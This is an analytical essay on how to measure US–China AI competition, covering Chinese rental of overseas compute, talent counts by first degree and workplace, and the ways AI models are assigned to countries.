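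Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for its Japanese capacity in December 2025, or $80,000 per chip over the life of the contract. This price can be used to estimate the number of chips in rentals reported only in dollars. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report about Nscale, a British neocloud whose Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent. At Tencent's Japanese price, $3 billion would rent 37,500 chips, or about 94,000 H100-equivalents. The table lists only about 20,000 H100-equivalents at Nscale's sites, so it may be missing most of the company's Chinese business. The comparison is rough because the contracts may differ in length and the GB300 is a newer chip.

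ByteDance rents computing power in Norway from Nscale through Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary that provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Nscale did not mention ByteDance in the filings for its US share listing, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An analyst who assigned users to countries by place of registration would have counted Nscale's main customer as Singaporean.

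INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that trains AI systems for finance and science, is much smaller than ByteDance. Companies of its size can evidently rent computing power abroad too, and they attract less attention from reporters. Tan adds that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

### King's range and ChinaTalk's simulation

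King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anything from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure comes from subtraction:

1. Start with the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025.
2. Remove sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million.
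3. Remove what the cloud companies have set aside for American frontier labs, including sites that opened as late as May 2026. About 11 million remain.
4. Sort out Epoch AI's "Other" category, which mixes cloud companies with different kinds of buyers. This leaves about 9 million for rent.

Chinese companies could use all 9 million chips for rent only if every other commercial customer in the world left, so King considers that figure an upper limit and far too high as an estimate of actual use. Press reports and company disclosures indicate that Chinese firms rent 670,000 chips, about 7 percent of the total. King thinks the true number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate.

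The 670,000 figure is described as a lower bound, but it could be too high. The five smaller rentals in the table make up less than a quarter of it, so most of the rest presumably comes from large projects such as Oracle's. If reporters gave the planned size of some of those projects, less compute would have been running when King wrote.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes, which was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is confirmed, and wide for the Johor cluster. It used tender documents and press reports to set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for Chinese use of American, European and other Asian data centers. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals and combined these inputs in a simulation, like the one Epoch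 AI used for smuggling, to produce a range of totals.

The allowance for undiscovered rentals may explain much of the difference between the two estimates, and it is the hardest input to check. Both estimates draw on many of the same news reports, so their rough agreement adds little confidence in either.

Claims about how much renting adds to China's compute vary mostly because they use different totals for the compute already inside China. King writes that ChinaTalk's figure for rented compute would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent. Measured against ChinaTalk's own total of about 1.8 million chips inside China, the increase is 56 percent. An increase of 80 percent requires a smaller total, such as one that excludes smuggled chips.

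### A check from the demand side

A companion study by ChinaTalk estimates how much compute China's AI services need, wherever the chips are. It has four steps:

1. Add up the compute needed to answer users' requests, from chatbots and business software to product recommendations and surveillance. The total is 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously.
2. Divide by 55 percent, because chips that serve users are idle at night and between requests. This gives 431,000 installed.
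3. Add 128,000 for training. The study assumes 298 million chip-hours of training a year and 2,336 working hours per chip, since training clusters are busy for only about four months. The subtotal is about 558,000.
4. Divide by 20 percent, the assumed share of all China's chips doing anything at a given moment. The result is 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk's supply-side study also reached 2.8 million, by adding up chips bought legally, smuggled, made in China and rented abroad. The two authors compared their results only after finishing, and they see the match as a sign that their estimates may be about right.

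The last step makes the match much less impressive. If 20 percent of the chips are active at a given moment, the number to divide by 20 percent is the amount of active compute. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because step 2 added them. Training averages about 34,000 H100-equivalents over the year (298 million hours divided by 8,760), so active compute is about 271,000:

$$\frac{237{,}000+34{,}000}{0.20}\approx 1.36\ \text{million}$$

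This figure is lower than ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips inside China alone, so there would be no need for rented ones. The original 2.8 million holds only if the 20 percent means the share of chips in regular service, but the study defines it differently.

Even without this problem, the result would be of little use for estimating rentals. The study's plausible range for the last step is 10 to 30 percent, which gives a total of 5.6 million chips at the low end and 1.9 million at the high end. Subtracting the 1.8 million chips in China leaves between 0.1 and 3.8 million to rent abroad. The study's more useful finding is that most Chinese AI use needs little computing power. Together, 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, while businesses' automated use needs about 50,000.

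### China's share by use

The calculation starts with Epoch AI's ownership figure, just over 5 percent of about 20 million H100-equivalents. It then adds Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips and one of the two estimates of rented chips.

| What counts as Chinese | Added | Total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made by Huawei | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | About 5% |
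| Plus smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.71 million | About 9% |
| Plus rented chips, **King's estimate** | 0.67 million | 2.38 million | **12%** |
| Or plus rented chips, **ChinaTalk's estimate** | 1.03 million | 2.74 million | **14%** |

The total stays at 20 million throughout because the smuggled and rented chips are already counted under American hyperscalers or "Other". Including the smaller Chinese chip designers that this table leaves out would add about one percentage point to each share.

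The effect on the US–China gap depends on who owns the rented chips. Chips that ByteDance rents from Oracle move from the American total to the Chinese one, while chips that Tencent rents from a Japanese company leave the American total unchanged. If American companies own 77 percent of the world's compute and only chips rented to Chinese companies are reassigned from their owner's country, the American lead over China is about 9 to 1 before rentals are counted. With ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals, the lead falls to 5.6 to 1 if none of the rented chips' owners are American, and to 5.2 to 1 if all of them are. With King's estimate, the ratios are 6.5 to 1 and 6.2 to 1, respectively.

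China has 10 percent of the world's compute if smuggling and renting are both at the low end of their published ranges, and 22 percent if both are at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely, because the two estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If Chinese companies actually rented King's upper limit of 9 million, China would be using more than half of the world's AI compute. That is hard to believe, because its developers complain of shortages and American clouds have many other customers.

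Megaspeed's chips could be counted twice. Epoch includes part of the company's volume in its smuggling estimate, but Megaspeed also rents out chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers can use them remotely. If all its chips stayed there and the rental estimates already include them, the smuggling median should fall by about 170,000 and China's share by just under one percentage point. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes Blackwell chips that two Chinese firms installed in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, so some restricted chips did reach China, but recent reporting does not establish how many came through Megaspeed.

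A mismatch in dates probably matters more. The 20 million is the world stock at the end of 2025, but both rental estimates date from 2026 and may include chips delivered that year. At recent growth rates, the world stock would have reached 29 to 33 million H100-equivalents by late May 2026. King's 670,000 would then be 2.0 to 2.3 percent of the total instead of 3.4, and ChinaTalk's 1.03 million would be 3.1 to 3.5 percent instead of 5.1. Matching the dates properly would require the start date of each lease, which is rarely public.

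The calculation also adds the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad to China's total without subtracting the compute that foreigners use in China. Chinese clouds rent some of their own compute to foreigners, and DeepSeek answers requests from many foreign users on hardware in China. If the customer of a service counts as the user, that compute should not count toward China's total. ChinaTalk also describes its rental figure as compute that China *can access*, and some of it is presumably open to American customers too. Both corrections would lower China's share, but nobody has estimated by how much.

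### Whether rented compute should count as Chinese

Tan reports an argument that each rental is too small to matter on its own, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This is reasonable for the largest models of 2026, but the cluster could train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. INF Tech's cluster could do that much work in about three weeks. ByteDance's Aolani cluster is almost 16 times as large.

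ChinaTalk argues that a different limit, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents Chinese companies from using this compute for large-scale training. A reader's objection that delay should not be a barrier is convincing, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and collect results. The reader thinks Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in Southeast Asia also count against ChinaTalk's view.

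The better reason for leaving rented compute out of China's total is that others can cut off access to it. After Washington put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist, the data center company DayOne cut ties with it, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A company with chips in its own building in Shanghai does not face this risk. Tan also notes that American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from US cloud providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal what it is working on.

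A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips abroad keeps any model it has already trained on them and can run it elsewhere, so the training is a lasting gain for China. Rented capacity used to answer customers' requests lasts only as long as the lease, and the company loses it the same day if access is cut off.

The 12 to 14 percent figure is better for comparing what each country's developers can do this year, because Chinese companies are using the rented chips now. A comparison of what each side could rely on in a conflict should leave those chips out and use about 9 percent. Listing the rented 3 to 5 percentage points separately lets readers make either comparison.

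### What the November 2026 rule could do

Every rental in the table, even INF Tech's, is more than seven times the size at which the new US rule requires a licence, about 760 H100s. If all the large rentals ended and nothing replaced them, China's share by use would fall back to about 9 percent. If half of them ended, it would be 10 to 11 percent. Counts by ownership and location would not change, because the chips would stay in the same buildings with the same owners, who would look for other customers.

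The rule has already affected new business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At Tencent's price in Japan, that would rent about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting this from the current rental estimates would be a mistake, because much of it was probably for capacity that was not yet running, and the figure may include spending other than rent.

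Alibaba warned that the rule could affect part of its data center expansion abroad, according to Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). In Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

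Chinese companies can still rent clusters below the threshold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train at home and serve users from abroad. Chinese companies can also apply for licences or rent from clouds inside the United States, where supplying chips involves no export. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage companies to use American clouds. That shift would leave China's share by use unchanged, but more of the chips counted in it would be subtracted from the American total. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives by May, would give the Commerce Department authority over rentals from American clouds too.

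Foreign governments will also influence the result. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible penalties. These possible penalties give Malaysia and its neighbours a reason to cooperate, but Tan points out that strict checks on customers could push data centers there towards Chinese chips. Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export, so that risk is greater after 2027.

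The rule may not last in its present form. Before it appeared, Tan argued that Washington could use a cloud cutoff as leverage only once, and that Beijing might retaliate as it had in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports after the affiliates rule. Washington suspended that rule within six weeks. If it suspends this one too, Chinese companies could resume many of these rentals quickly, because the data centers are already built. The first real evidence will come after 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing sites to obtain a licence.

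## Researchers and models with ties to both countries

Researchers move between countries, and people in several countries can work on the same AI model. A researcher who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Chinese under the origin rule and American under the location rule. Talent counts usually include both figures, although headlines often quote only one.

### How a talent count works

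Most counts follow four steps:

1. Choose a selective conference, usually NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts about a quarter of the papers submitted.
2. Take a sample of the accepted papers or their authors.
3. Record the country where each author took a first degree, as a stand-in for country of origin.
4. Record where each author now works or studies.

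Researchers use the first degree because people list it on their CVs, while birthplace and citizenship are seldom public.

MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, used this method in its Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences. For 2019 it drew 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

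MacroPolo closed in 2025, and others have since counted the authors at that year's NeurIPS conference. In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. In September the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covered more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. These were people with full career histories on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results.

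The table compares the four counts. The 2022 shares by first degree come from Webjosh's *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a repost of a *New York Times* article.

| Conference and count | First degree in China | First degree in US | Working in China | Working in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 20% | 11% | **59%** |
| 2022, MacroPolo | Almost half | About 18% | 28% | **42%** |
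| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 12% | **37%** | 32% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 13% | **41%** | 34% |

In 2019 and 2022, China led when researchers were assigned to the country of their first degree, while the United States led when they were assigned to the country where they worked. By 2025, China led under both rules. Switching from first degree to workplace moved the balance towards the United States by 57 percentage points in 2019, but by only 34 to 38 points in 2025.

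The number of researchers working in a country differs from the number who took their first degree there because of migration, and the difference equals arrivals minus departures. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact figures for the Carnegie workplace shares, 40.6 percent for China and 34.2 percent for the United States, and 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) gives the sample as 10,280 people. About 4,170 of them therefore work in China and 3,520 in the United States. Carnegie puts China's net loss at 1,729 researchers and the American net gain at 2,145. Adding the loss to China's total and subtracting the gain from the American total gives about 5,900 people with a first degree from China and 1,370 with one from the United States, which are the 57 and 13 percent in the table.

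Carnegie found that 69 percent of the Chinese-educated researchers, or about 4,070 people, stayed in China, where they made up around 98 percent of all the researchers working there. The Economist found that about 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from the United States, and the same share had one from China. The American total by workplace therefore depends heavily on immigration, while China's depends on keeping its own graduates.

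The American share fell to 34 percent, but the size of the drop depends on the starting figure. Carnegie's comparison starts from 46 percent in 2022, which makes the drop 12 points. Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 percent for MacroPolo's study of that year, which makes it 8. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, though counting American companies' foreign labs as American would raise the US share.

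### What the conference counts miss

The Economist and Carnegie studied the same conference, but their figures for the share of authors with a first degree from China differ by six percentage points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, since even the smaller sample has almost 4,000 authors. A more likely cause is that Carnegie needed full career histories. If university researchers fill in their OpenReview profiles more completely than company employees do, Carnegie's sample leans towards universities, and probably towards China.

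A ranking based on data from the research tracker AI World, reported by KrASIA, fits this explanation. It places Google second among authors' institutions at the 2025 conference, behind Tsinghua University, while Carnegie's top three are Peking University, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. This is weak evidence, because the rankings may also differ in how they count authors.

Counting researchers by their NeurIPS papers may overstate China's position. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies publish more openly than American labs. A researcher who leaves Stanford for OpenAI and stops publishing is no longer counted, despite still working in California.

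Counts of larger groups differ even on which country is ahead. Digital Science, a data firm, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. According to Stanford HAI's annual index, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". Stanford's group includes developers, while students make up 47 percent of Digital Science's cohort in China and about 30 percent in the West. A claim about "AI talent" therefore has to specify who is counted as well as how they are assigned to countries.

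The comparison can also depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Authors in the United States contributed about 32 percent of the papers at a large AI conference in 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Adding Hong Kong's 7.7 percent to mainland China's share took China past half. One commenter, partly in jest, wanted to add Singapore and Chinese-American researchers too. That would mean counting by ancestry, so a Chinese-American born and educated in California would count as Chinese, which none of the six rules does.

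Changes in method can also look like changes in talent. AI World took affiliations from OpenReview registrations for NeurIPS 2025 but used a different source for ICLR 2026, another leading conference, so differences between its two counts may come from the new source as well as the different conference.

### How many Chinese researchers have stayed in America

A conference count shows where this year's authors are but not what happened to earlier ones, so Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 675 authors from 2019. Exactly 100 had a first degree from China and were at American institutions that year. The pair looked up where each of the 100 was in 2025, using the same kinds of public sources as the original study.

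Eighty-seven of the researchers were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the company employees worked for one of seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

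With a sample of 100, the true retention rate for this group is probably between 79 and 92 percent. Even the low end is inconsistent with a mass return. But a head count weights everyone equally, and the ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded startups, two took leading posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

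The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28 percent in 2025. These figures seem to conflict with Sheehan and Zhuang's, but the two studies cover different people. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked researchers who already had positions in America in 2019, while The Economist's 2025 sample includes many who finished their studies later and faced tighter visa rules and a stronger Chinese job market. The Economist's percentage can also rise without anyone moving, because researchers who join secretive American labs stop publishing at the conference.

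Broader data on doctoral graduates also show high retention, with a slight decline. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) reports that from the early 2000s to the late 2010s, 85 to 95 percent of Chinese science and engineering doctoral graduates of American universities were still in the United States at least five years later. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were there in 2023.

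The bigger change is in arrivals. Fortune, citing the Stanford index, reports that the flow of AI researchers into the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, although more still enter than leave. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students last year, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. The US government has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

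*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner, but the list covers all of science, and ten departures are hard to interpret without the number who stayed. If 100 people in Carnegie's sample moved from American to Chinese workplaces, China's lead by workplace would grow by about two points, while its lead by first degree would not change.

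### The staff of DeepSeek and Meta

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, an April 2025 study by Johnston and Zegart at Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers the 223 people behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 24 percent had ties to American institutions, and 63 percent of that group had spent only one year in the United States.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update covers seven papers and 356 authors. It includes career records for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5 percent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Because 85 authors have no known affiliations, the share among all 356 could be from 41 to 65 percent. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

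The 80 researchers with any American affiliation are a minority in the study but its most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China. The Hoover paper concludes that American universities train people who then leave, and that China can also produce frontier researchers who never go to America. The second conclusion has clearer support, because more than half of the researchers with known careers fit that description.

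DeepSeek's researchers can appear more or less tied to other countries depending on whether a study counts degrees or affiliations. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Yet only ten of the 31 people whom Hoover calls the "Key Team", because their names are on all seven papers, had purely Chinese careers. The two groups may not be the same people, but both findings can be true even if they are, because a year as a visiting researcher in California counts as an affiliation but not as a degree.

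American labs employ many Chinese researchers. Metz and Tan, citing a company memo, report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that Meta named 11 new researchers when it announced its superintelligence team in June 2025. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. That list includes marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers alone was probably higher. Because the Meta figure is based on birthplace and the OpenAI figure on degrees, the gap between them is weak evidence of which company relies more on Chinese talent.

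### Hard cases for the first-degree test

A researcher's first degree is a convenient stand-in for origin, but it sometimes assigns them to a country that few people would expect. The table compares this measure with two ways of recording the workplace, using four cases.

| Researcher | Country of first degree | Workplace by location | Workplace by employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A naturalised American with a first degree from Shanghai who teaches at Stanford | China | United States | United States |
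| Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton | **United States** | United States | United States |
| Kaiming He while at Microsoft's Beijing lab | China | China | **United States** |
| Kaiming He now, at MIT and Google DeepMind | China | United States | United States |

Counts by country of origin classify researchers from China as Chinese even after they become American citizens. Simon notes that many scientists and engineers from China are now American citizens. The Treasury's investment rule, by contrast, would not count them towards Chinese ownership of a startup.

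The first-degree test makes the opposite error with Li, a leading computer vision researcher. She grew up in China but is counted as American because she took her first degree in the US. MacroPolo (2019) acknowledged this problem in an earlier study and used the location of an author's high school when it could find that information. This helps classify people who moved as students, but few researchers list their high school.

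Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's Beijing lab, he and his colleagues wrote the paper on ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks that many later models adopted. *Nature* found that it was the most cited research paper of the twenty-first century. The work is assigned to China if it is counted by the lab's location, and to the United States if it is counted by Microsoft's headquarters.

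The Beijing lab also affects the follow-up study, because Sheehan and Zhuang define an American institution by its headquarters. A Microsoft employee in Beijing could therefore be among the 100 researchers in the original group and the 87 who stayed. The Economist describes the group as "Chinese-born, America-based", which replaces the study's criteria, a Chinese degree and an American employer, with birthplace and location. The difference is probably small, because so many of the 87 are professors at American universities.

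Assigning researchers to their employer's home country instead of the country where they work could matter more in the newest workplace count. If Carnegie's shares are by location, China leads by 6.4 percentage points. Moving the staff of American labs in China to the American column would change the gap by twice their share of the sample, so the two countries would tie if those staff made up 3.2 percent of it, or about 330 people. Moving the staff of Chinese companies' American offices to the Chinese column would partly offset this. KrASIA describes a company that recruited at the 2025 conference and has offices in San Jose, Seattle and Beijing.

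The classification of research partnerships also depends on whether a company's researchers are counted by its headquarters or by where they work. Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 prominent papers since 2018, more than any other company, according to a study by the research tracker alphaXiv that Metz and Tan cite. A paper by Microsoft's Beijing staff and Tsinghua professors is a US–China collaboration if classified by headquarters, but a purely Chinese one if classified by location.

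### What origin and workplace measure

A count by first degree reflects a country's schools and universities as they were years ago, since a researcher who presents at NeurIPS in 2025 may have graduated five or 20 years earlier. China's current lead therefore reflects past growth in its universities. China awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That ratio of 3.4 to 1 is close to the 4.4 to 1 in Carnegie's count by first degree, so much of China's lead in that count could come simply from having more graduates.

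Workplace is the better measure of what a country can do now. An engineer in California adds to American research wherever she studied, and her employer, colleagues and computing power are mostly there. But workplace is an incomplete measure because it leaves out access to computing power. A hundred researchers who share a small cluster can't run the same experiments as a hundred with unlimited access to a cluster, yet the two groups are equal in a workplace count.

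Neither measure shows loyalty. A first degree shows where someone studied at about age 20, but not their citizenship, family ties, political views or conduct. Two people from the same class at Tsinghua may now work for competing governments.

Some in Silicon Valley fear that Chinese employees will pass secrets to Beijing. Metz and Tan consider the fear reasonable and cite the theft of technical details from OpenAI in 2023. But they attribute the theft to a hacker who broke into the company's messaging system, so it is evidence that the secrets are valuable but doesn't show that Chinese staff are a risk. Simon accepts that intellectual property theft is a real problem and recommends tighter controls in sensitive fields, without excluding people by nationality.

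A more careful version of the worry is that a government can put pressure on researchers who live in its territory or have relatives there, whatever their loyalties. The Chinese government has reportedly restricted the travel of some AI founders. The country of a researcher's first degree may correlate loosely with exposure to such pressure, but it is a poor way to identify who is exposed, because it misses Chinese citizens who took their first degree in America and flags people who left China decades ago with their families.

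Treating origin as a sign of disloyalty can also push researchers to leave the United States for China, which changes their country in counts based on workplace. Sheehan and Zhuang report that several American prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and that in a 2021 survey 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the US government had racially profiled them. Suspicion can also lead researchers to change employers within the United States. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because of Anthropic's statements about China.

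### How a model gets a country

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's records of models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations. It assigns each model to a country by the location of the main organisation its authors belong to. A model whose authors belong to organisations in more than one country can count once for each country, as in Stanford HAI's count of 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025.

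In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg avoids double counting by dividing each model's training compute equally among the countries associated with it, however many institutions from each country took part. If three American universities and one Chinese university build a model together, each country is credited with half of the training compute.

Splitting credit for models shared between the United States and China hardly affects the comparison. Suppose the totals are 50 and 30, with four models counted in full for both countries. Counting each of those models as half for each country lowers the totals to 48 and 28, so the gap is still 20. Splitting has a larger effect when the partner is a third country, because only one of the two totals then falls.

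A third method assigns each model to the country where the developer's parent company has its headquarters.

### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, its parent company is in California, and its researchers work in both places and elsewhere. It develops the Gemini models, so the country it is assigned to affects some of the most important entries in databases of AI models.

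A Google DeepMind model assigned by the "location of the main organisation" is British if that organisation is Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and American if it is Google. A database that lists both countries counts the model once for each, equal splitting gives each country half, and assignment by the parent company's headquarters counts it only for the United States.

Britain has a fair claim to Google DeepMind work done mostly in London, just as China has a claim to ResNet. But Google, the American parent, can decide which models to release, and American authorities can regulate it directly. A comparison of American and Chinese control over frontier models should therefore count Gemini as American, while a comparison of where research happens should credit part of it to Britain.

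How a model is divided between countries matters more when an analyst weights models by training compute, as Poleg does. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations then counts as much as 1,000 models trained with $10^{23}$, so the way one large Gemini model is split can affect the totals more than all the small models in the database combined. However, Poleg can include only models with a compute estimate, so developers that keep their training secret may be left out.

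### Composer 2 and its Chinese base model

Cursor, an American coding startup, launched Composer 2 in 2026. Users soon discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model that Moonshot AI in Beijing had published for anyone to download (Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*). A Cursor co-founder later called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

Composer 2 is American by its developer's location and headquarters. Under the origin rule it is at least partly Chinese, because Moonshot did the initial training. An analyst could split the credit by training compute. If $C_b$ is the compute that Moonshot used for the base model and $C_n$ is what Cursor added, China's share is

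$$w_{\text{China}}=\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_n}$$

If models are divided between countries by training compute, and Moonshot used three times as much as Cursor, Composer 2 would count as 75 percent Chinese. This gives general and specialised training equal weight per unit of compute, which is doubtful when the later, specialised training is what makes the model good at programming.

Crediting China with part of Composer 2 can also count the same work twice, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, is already listed under China. In a total of national training compute, Kimi K2.5's compute should appear once, under China, and only Cursor's own training of Composer 2 should be added to the American total. In a count of models, Composer 2 can remain a full American entry, with a note naming its base model.

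The origin rule also sets no natural limit on how far back to trace a technology. Kimi came from a Beijing company whose founder trained in Pittsburgh, and modern models depend on ideas, such as ResNet, from many countries. It makes sense to stop at the model whose weights the developer used, so that Kimi counts but the general ideas that every laboratory shares do not.

Meta's Muse Spark is harder to assign to a country. Gordon writes that Meta trained it partly using Alibaba's Qwen but doesn't specify how. If Meta started from Qwen's weights, Muse Spark resembles Composer 2. If Meta only used text generated by Qwen, then Qwen was closer to a source of training data.

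### The model counts under each rule

The table uses Stanford's totals of 50 American and 30 Chinese models to show how much these choices could matter. It assumes that ten of the American models come from Google DeepMind and also count as British. It also assumes that no other model has ties to two countries, except in the last two rows, which suppose that two other American models were built on Chinese ones. These assumptions are only for illustration, and Composer 2 itself belongs in the count for 2026.

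| Rule | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count for every author's country | **50** | **30** | 20 |
| Equal split among countries | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind counted only in London | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Parent company's headquarters | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Parent's headquarters, with credit for Chinese base models split equally | 49 | 31 | 18 |
| Parent's headquarters, with full credit to the Chinese base models | 48 | 32 | 16 |

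Google DeepMind has the larger effect because more models are assumed for it. A single model built on a Chinese base can matter more, because full credit moves it to China's column instead of a third country's. The United States stays ahead in every row. Ten of its 50 models would have to count as Chinese for the two countries to tie at 40.
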